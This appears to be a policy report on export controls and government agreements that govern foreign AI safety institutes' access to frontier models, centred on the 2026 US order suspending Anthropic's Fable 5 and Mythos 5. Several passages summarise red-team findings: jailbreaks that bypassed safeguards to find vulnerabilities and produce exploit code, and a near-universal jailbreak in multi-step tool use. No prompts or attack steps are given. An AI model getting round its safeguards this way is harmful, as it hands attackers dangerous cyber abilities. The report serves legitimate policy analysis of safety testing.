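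Biological findings have no exclusion like the one for vulnerability disclosure. The control list includes technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and whether sharing it requires a license depends on the organism, the information and the destination. A transcript in which a model corrects a failed step in producing a listed toxin could be controlled, while a statement that the model outscored experts on a biology test would not be. Nuclear weapons design falls under the stricter Atomic Energy Act, and classification rules still apply to findings from classified tests even if the EAR allow sharing them.

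Published information is generally outside the EAR, so once the 2024 reports were online, an evaluator in any country could use them without asking BIS. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that researchers send to foreign co-authors with the intention of publishing it, which would help two institutes that are drafting a joint report. It does not cover findings that the institutes mean to keep secret, and a responsible evaluator would not publish a working attack just to avoid the license requirement.

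UK AISI would also have to check British export law. The cyber controls come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export rules, and the UK has similar entries on its own export control list.

### What governments have promised each other

The American and British governments agreed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes its key elements and describes a partnership between the two institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement adds that they would share information and exchange expert staff. Two months later, UK AISI sent its Claude results to Washington, a transfer that FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* credits to the institutes' agreement. As with model access, though, the governments could not use the memorandum to waive a promise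 that one of them had made to a developer.

The United Kingdom and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. They plan regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also promises better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence for decades.

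UK AISI could use these channels to send Canada a finding that it would not put in an ordinary email, because the five governments already have secure systems, vetted staff and agreed ways of handling secrets. A developer might consent to sharing more readily if it trusted the channel, but UK AISI would still need that consent if it had promised the developer confidentiality. Governments that share intelligence also normally expect the recipient to ask before passing it on, so Canada would normally need to ask the UK before forwarding the finding to France.

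The two governments promised less on testing, where they will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their announcement does not mention access to models. Canada may learn of UK AISI's findings sooner, but the announcement gives it no new way to check them by testing the models.

Most other countries lack even this channel. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, and its memorandum with the UK also covers information on new abilities and risks. Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety with the UK in June 2026, but it is not in the Five Eyes. Six of the International Network's ten members, including France and Japan, are also outside it. UK AISI would need another secure arrangement to send Germany and these six members the sensitive parts of a report.

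## Export controls on model weights

The US government has put AI model weights on its list of controlled exports only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it on 19 November 2026. A developer no longer needs a license to send a model abroad merely because the model is powerful, though people still cite 4E091 as current law.

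The old entry is still useful to foreign evaluators because it shows which organisations abroad BIS would let hold a copy of a frontier model, and on what conditions. A future administration that wanted to control weights again could start from the same text.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry was part of a larger regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted the advanced chips used for training. The 4 in the entry's number stands for computers and the E for technology. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifies controlling weights on the grounds that a model's design and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, which may be much easier than training new weights.

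BIS wrote that exporting an advanced model to any country increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls. A copy held by UK AISI would carry this risk too.

The entry applied only to closed-weight models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computational operations in training. A common way to estimate this figure is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data:

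6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the threshold, so even a closed model of that size would have escaped the control.

BIS exempted all open-weight models, however large. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, since a license requirement achieves little if the recipient can download a better model for free. A foreign institute could therefore have received many older or smaller models without a license and practised white-box methods on them. But the unreleased model it most wanted to test would usually have been stronger than any open-weight model. The second exemption would have covered that model only after someone published the weights of a stronger one, which would be too late for a test before release.

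### Who could have had a copy

BIS required a license to send controlled weights to any recipient in any country. It planned to judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient accepted. Even if BIS approved an application, the review could have taken up the week or so that outside evaluators often get to test a model.

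Institutes in some countries could have avoided applying for a license. BIS created a license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for organisations headquartered in certain countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* gives the number as 18. They included the UK, France, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, but only ten of the EU's 27 members.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which sets out the conditions. The recipient and any ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in a listed country. The recipient could store the weights elsewhere, but not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The storage site also had to meet three of BIS's security guidelines for data centres by January 2026. BIS required a signed certificate from buyers of chips but not from recipients of weights.

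| Organisation seeking a copy | Headquarters | What the rule would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | London | No license application, if storage was secure enough |
| AI Office | Brussels | Probably the same, because Belgium was on the list |
| ENISA | Athens | A license, because Greece was not on the list |
| Singapore's institute | Singapore | A license |
| Kenya's institute | Nairobi | A license |
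| A new international agency | Geneva or Vienna | A license, because neither Switzerland nor Austria was on the list |

The two EU bodies could therefore have faced different rules for the same model. Their rows are less certain than the others because BIS wrote the exception mainly with companies in mind, and BIS might have treated EU bodies differently from national ones.

The exception also covered reexports. If the developer agreed, UK AISI could have forwarded its copy to the French institute without asking BIS, but would have needed a license to send it to Singapore. The exception was fairly generous to institutes in favoured countries, provided they could afford the secure storage. Institutes in most countries could have tested a model on a local copy only if BIS granted a license.

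### Weights made or altered abroad

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to extend the control to some models that had never been in the United States. Such a rule applies American law to items made abroad with American technology. BIS had already used rules of this kind for chips.

The test for weights was whether they had been produced abroad by a "plant", or a major component of one, that was itself subject to the EAR as a listed advanced chip or computer. In practice the plant would have been a data centre. If a French company had trained a closed model in France, above the threshold and using chips covered by American rules, it would have needed a BIS license to give Singapore's institute a copy, even if no American company had worked on the model.

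The rule also covered weights that someone abroad had trained further or changed. AGORA's copy gives two examples, both of which evaluators use: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory). If an institute in London had fine-tuned its copy of a model to refuse fewer requests, the new weights would also have been controlled, and the institute would still have needed a license to send them to a country not on the list.

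BIS also warned cloud companies that it expected them to ask whether a customer meant to export a controlled model's weights if the customer was renting computers to help train the model and had its headquarters outside the favoured countries. This could have affected an institute in Singapore or Kenya that rented American computers to retrain a model for testing. The cloud company would have had a legal reason to ask what would happen to the altered copy, though it would not necessarily have refused the institute.

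### From non-enforcement to repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that the administration thought the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

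The interim period lasted 18 months. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation", which the government's regulatory agenda had described as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the draft in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Entry 4E091 stayed in the printed regulations throughout, which probably explains some of the confusion about whether it still applies.

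An instruction to enforcement staff does not repeal a regulation. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance during this period. A developer could reasonably have relied on the announcement to give UK AISI a copy of its weights, but a more cautious one could have worried that a later administration would object to a transfer made while the entry was still in force.

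The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended this uncertainty by repealing the Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS states in the rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The repeal took effect on publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027.

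National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS removed the rule on foreign-produced weights, the country tiers, the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception and 4E091. Losing the exception does not hurt foreign institutes, because the requirement it exempted them from is also gone. BIS kept its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American law may therefore still control the chips in a French company's data centre, but a model trained on them no longer comes under the EAR for that reason alone.

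BIS could change the rule after the comment period. It could also write a new entry for weights without an act of Congress, as it did with 4E091.

### What still applies to a copy of the weights

Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR. Without an entry of their own, they normally fall into EAR99, the category for items that BIS regulates but does not list individually. A developer can usually send an EAR99 item to London, Paris, Tokyo or Singapore without a license.

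Some exports of EAR99 items do need a licence. BIS restricts them according to the destination (embargoed countries such as Iran), the recipient (many of the organisations on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties) and the use (including weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence). A developer sending weights to an allied institute would still have to check all three, but these restrictions are unlikely to be an obstacle if the institute is civilian. An institute that works closely with its country's intelligence services might need legal advice, although the strictest of these limits are aimed at countries such as China and Russia.

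A model trained on controlled technical information is a harder case. If the training data included instructions for producing a listed toxin, the recipient might be able to extract those instructions from the weights, and the developer would have to consider whether it was exporting the instructions as well as the model.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company with an is-informed letter, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that it will restrict named models that are not on any list. A foreign institute therefore can't treat the repeal of 4E091 as a lasting right to receive weights. Since the repeal, though, when an American developer refuses to give an allied institute a copy, the reason is more likely to be security, commercial secrecy or government pressure than a published export control on weights.

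### China's catalogue of restricted technology

China has its own list-based export control, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company needs a license to export a technology in its restricted category. In August 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis and some technology for voice and interactive interfaces.

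The 2020 additions to China's catalogue describe kinds of technology and set no threshold for model weights like the one in 4E091. Part of a chatbot might fit the wording on interactive interfaces, so a Chinese developer could not safely assume that the catalogue excludes a closed model. Foreign evaluators often don't need a private copy, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Whether the catalogue covers closed models would matter more if those developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, or if a foreign institute wanted the weights before release.

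### The new control on computing power

The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts access to chips. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to chips and servers and does not mention model weights. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence.) According to the press release, BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

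A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain organisations. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says there are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It equates the computing power threshold, 12 million units of "total processing performance", to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

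An institute in Paris that rents computers to run a model is not one of these organisations, so its use does not count towards the threshold. The rule may still affect it. Data centres now have to find out who owns and controls their customers, and may ask a government institute too. A centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or may face restrictions on future exports. If it could no longer get new chips, its other customers would also be affected.

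The controls would affect a Chinese evaluator more directly. If a Chinese institute rented more than the threshold amount of computing power in Malaysia to run or retrain a model, the data centre would need a license. Most tests require much less than the threshold, but BIS counts the total that a centre, or a group of linked centres, provides to all the covered organisations. Even a small test could therefore require a license if Chinese companies were already renting almost the threshold amount from the same centre or group.

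BIS also interprets providing computing power "for" a Chinese company broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble as covering a non-Chinese customer that trains models for such a company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. CAISI and UK AISI did none of these things for Moonshot AI when they tested Kimi K3. An institute that retrained a Chinese model to repair a dangerous flaw and returned it to the developer would be closer to being covered, though only computing above the threshold would create a problem.

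The clearest effect on an evaluator outside China is in Singapore. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Singapore's institute could now receive an American model's weights without a list-based license but still need a license to import the chips to run them. It could avoid needing the chip license by renting computing power from an American company's data centre or using chips already in the country.

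Opponents may challenge part of the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory power to regulate the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted such a power, but Congress has not passed it.

These rules do not make it an export for the French institute to send prompts to a model in California. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not treated foreign use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the new rule materially narrows this position but does not overturn it.

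## Treating remote access as an export

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if the person only sent prompts to Anthropic's computers. BIS had historically not treated this kind of remote use as an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and no court is known to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

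### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. Claude Mythos Preview is a separate, earlier model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. Some accounts confuse it with Mythos 5, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer, which dates the release of Mythos 5 to April.

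Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary.

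HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions that needed a license, including sending the model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR's definition of a foreign person includes foreign governments and international organisations as well as individuals, so it covered UK AISI and would cover an international testing agency.

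The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

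Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. With that data, Anthropic might be able to obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. The government would then hear fewer complaints from American customers and might keep the order in force longer.

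### Why the department acted

The fullest account of what led to the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that in its own tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

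If Anthropic is right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to single out Fable 5, because an attacker could already get the same help elsewhere. But this doesn't show the safeguards were sound, because a jailbreak that has produced only minor findings so far might produce worse ones with more effort.

UK AISI had found stronger evidence of a problem. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. Within a few hours of getting access, he and a colleague had a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of an attack in which the model used software tools. Davies described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that no tester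 had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's account but sounds more reassuring. It is not publicly known whether the British result influenced the US government.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members of Congress asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the safeguards strong but thought the consequences of a failure were too serious. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's evaluation to know whether it reached that conclusion.

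Kessler's answer also suggests that the results of a voluntary test can contribute to an export control. A developer might therefore hesitate to give CAISI its most revealing material.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the change allowed Anthropic to release the model to more than 100 American institutions, and that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach someone it was not meant for.

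Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The department knew which organisations would use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made several commitments to the US government, though no similar ones to a foreign institute. These include expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

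| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public. | Anthropic releases it to a few Glasswing partners. |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a license for every foreign person, and Anthropic shuts it down worldwide. | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Listed organisations can use it again, together with their foreign employees. |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the license requirement. | The same |
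| 1 July | Users worldwide have access again. | A set of US organisations has access, while Anthropic and the government are still discussing other partners. |

The withdrawal did not immediately restore foreign access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. It no longer needed a license to give them access, so any remaining restriction was either informal or Anthropic's own choice.

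### Foreign testers during the 18 days

The British government asked for an exemption but did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. Another official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 country would be "completely illogical", according to the excerpt in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

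The Post described the request as covering British nationals and companies in general. Anthropic would have struggled to apply such an exemption because it could not tell who was British. An exemption for a single government institute would have been much simpler, but no public report says whether anyone asked for one.

There is also no public record of what happened to UK AISI's access. The order required Anthropic to get a license before letting the institute use either model, and Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. The Stack quotes Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as saying that UK AISI could not help Anthropic with the vulnerabilities while the ban lasted. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also counts foreign safety institutes among those affected. Neither source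 cites anyone at UK AISI or Anthropic on this point, so both may have inferred it from the order.

UK AISI therefore probably lost access on 12 June. The 26 June exemption is unlikely to have helped it, because Chatham House describes all the listed companies and agencies as American. From 30 June Anthropic could have restored the institute's access without a license, but the date it did so is not public. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in late July, so the interruption may have lasted much longer than 18 days for that model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

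CAISI, by contrast, seems to have continued testing. Anthropic trained the new classifier after the order arrived, and reported on 30 June that CAISI had already tested it. The order did not prevent this, because an American official who uses an American model in the United States is not a foreign person. If UK AISI lost access during the same period, the team that had found one of the most serious known weaknesses in Fable 5 could not check whether the new safeguards fixed it.

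Lutnick restricted the models but not the findings from earlier tests. UK AISI could still have shared those findings with another institute if its confidentiality obligations and the ordinary controls on technology allowed it. But neither institute could have rerun the jailbreak on the same model to confirm the result.

Anthropic could in principle have applied for a license naming UK AISI, but whether it did is not public. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, while BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. The government could therefore cut off a foreign tester's access more quickly than it could restore it through the normal licensing process.

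### Whether using a model exports it

When an evaluator in London sends a prompt to a model in California, only the model's answer leaves the United States. The evaluator receives no weights or source code and has no copy of the software to run elsewhere.

BIS considered similar arrangements for ordinary cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it treated supplying computing capacity as a service outside the EAR. The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion with software that customers use remotely without downloading it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says BIS has consistently held that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is also transferred. The law firm adds that industry has relied widely on the opinions and that they were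 still on BIS's website at the end of June.

These opinions are strong evidence of how BIS understood its own rules, but they don't prevent it from adopting a different reading. But a private letter to one company is a poor way to announce such a change, because other cloud companies with foreign customers could not tell whether the old opinions still protected them.

The government's position is weaker still for foreign nationals inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompts does not release the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a foreign person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it. Theoretical or potential access is also not enough, and the person must actually learn something about the technology.

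| What happens | Usual reading of the EAR | Under the order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a UK AISI server in London. | An export | License required |
| UK AISI staff in London send prompts to a model in California. | Not an export | License required |
| A British evaluator sends prompts while visiting San Francisco. | Probably not a deemed export | License required |
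| A British engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights in San Francisco. | Probably a deemed export | License required |

The order's restriction on the weights themselves was easier to justify, since a copy of the weights is a working model. But not every export requires a license. The government had already said it would not enforce 4E091, the entry for model weights, so it needed another basis for requiring a license.

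The Commerce Department could defend its treatment of remote access by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a user can copy much of what a model does this way, remote access resembles a slow transfer of the model. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using distillation to extract its models' abilities.

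The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, but giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. This is a good answer for people inside the country, but it is less helpful for an evaluator in London, because sending object code abroad is still an export. A better answer in that case is that only some kinds of use risk distillation, and a government institute testing under an agreement with the developer is unlikely to attempt it.

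Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor the essay cites, suggests that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop an item on the control list. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. It would also affect testers directly, because they try to get the kind of answer that might be controlled. But Lutnick restricted all use of the two models, including harmless requests, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

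The essay suggests that Anthropic could also argue that the EAR exempt software that is already widely available to the public. This defence seems to conflict with the argument that users never receive the model. If letting people send prompts does not give them the software, it is hard to see how it could count as publishing the software.

### The two legal grounds

Even if remote access could count as an export, Lutnick needed legal authority to require a license for it. He relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, and on a section of the EAR.

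Section 4817(b)(1) lets the department impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows the department to do this by informing a person that a license is required, so an is-informed letter is a suitable tool. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Lutnick would have to show either that the models belonged to a technology already identified or that he could act without this step.

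Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him about the process in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that the law did not require one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it is a weaker answer when the department also relies on a statute that has its own procedure for identifying the technology.

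The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military-intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China and Russia. This ground has some support. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, an ability that would be valuable to an intelligence service. Semafor also reports that US officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

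An item can be diverted through a friendly country, so the department could reasonably look beyond direct exports to China and Russia. Requiring a license for every foreign person is much harder to justify. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic for years, and the department gave no reason to think UK AISI would pass the model to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the diversion risk has a factual basis but says a worldwide license requirement on this basis is unprecedented.

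Both grounds also depend on export law covering the models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may never before have classed a whole model as controlled technology, as opposed to the weights or code behind it. The regulations define technology as information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item the models were needed for.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many American sanctions, might give the government broader powers. Sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard essay. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and the president would first have to declare a national emergency. The law would be difficult to use against testers in Britain or France.

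The legal case for controlling copies of the weights was reasonable, at least where there was a real risk of diversion, but the case for requiring a license from every foreign user was weak. A narrower order covering only Mythos 5 and exempting vetted institutes would have been easier to defend, although it would still have had to overcome the advisory opinions.

### The Remote Access Security Act

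Congress was already considering giving BIS power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to cover foreign persons who use an American item through a network connection, including the internet. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

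Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects legislators' view that BIS would need more authority to regulate remote access. This supports the critics, especially since BIS backed the bill. But it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose laws to confirm powers an agency may already have, and only one chamber has passed this bill.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it there. A separate Senate version has been before the same committee since December 2025, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither has had any reported action since.

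The bill would authorise BIS to write controls on remote access, but would not by itself require UK AISI to get a license. BIS could exempt allied governments, as it did with model weights in the Diffusion Rule. If BIS used the law to publish clear conditions, that could be better for a foreign institute than a private letter. But the bill would also remove the best legal argument against a future order on remote access.

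### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes software for managing litigation and employs developers in Canada, who were using Fable 5 when it was switched off.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and, as Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports, to restore its access while the case continued. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Its complaint also included the argument about informational materials.

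The case faced two obstacles apart from the merits. First, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. Legion would therefore have had to persuade the judge that the department had acted entirely outside its statutory powers or had violated the Constitution. Second, Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Fable 5 became available again.

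American courts generally do not decide cases about orders that no longer affect anyone. A judge can make an exception if the government might easily repeat what it did. Legion would have a fair argument for an exception, since BIS has not given up the power to send another letter. No ruling or dismissal appears to be public.

A foreign institute would probably find it even harder to use the courts. Its agreement with the developer is voluntary, so it has no right to test the model. Its government also might not want a public dispute with the US government, and a lawsuit would be too slow to save a testing period of a week or two.

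### After the withdrawal

The order was effective despite its legal weaknesses. One letter ended foreign access to two models within hours, and the developer complied before a court could review the government's reasoning. A foreign institute in the middle of an evaluation would have lost access whether or not the department eventually won in court.

The withdrawal left open whether prompts to an American model are exports. The department did not publish a rule adopting that view or publicly reject it, and BIS's November 2026 rule on advanced chips did not settle the question. A foreign institute can again use an American model remotely without a license in ordinary circumstances, but a new is-informed letter could require one for a particular model.

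Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models of concern in a public holding category for items not yet on the control list and specify which technical features qualify a model for it. A foreign institute would then know in advance which models needed a license, and the developer could apply before testing began. BIS has not announced such a control for AI models.

Developers have a reason to consult the US government even when they don't need a license. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process that lets them give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of a developer's models if the developer stayed out of this process. He did not say that giving a model to an allied institute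 would prompt another letter, but a cautious developer would probably ask first. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI even though no license requirement had been published.

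## Government requests to test at home first

The US government can keep a new model from foreign evaluators without a legal order if the developer agrees to an official's request to withhold it. Such a request needs no license requirement or published rule, and it leaves a court very little to review. The closest public basis for such a request is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

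### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order concerns the protection of American computer systems. Its section on new models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.

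The order does not mention allies, foreign governments or foreign testing institutes, so it is unclear whether UK AISI could be a trusted partner. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives infrastructure companies as an example. A foreign institute that measures dangerous abilities is not an obvious fit, but the order does not exclude one. If UK AISI qualifies, the US government can have the model for up to 30 days before UK AISI gets it. Otherwise, the order leaves the timing to the developer.

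The order also places confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, which protect the developer but could prevent American officials from telling an ally what they found.

A developer that gave UK AISI a model on the first day would not break any rule in the order, which expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. However, Trump left the agencies' existing legal powers untouched, including BIS's power to send an is-informed letter.

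AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, know the details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check any terms it may have on foreign institutes. Officials told companies that the government planned to review only closed models, according to unnamed people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

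### UK AISI's access before September

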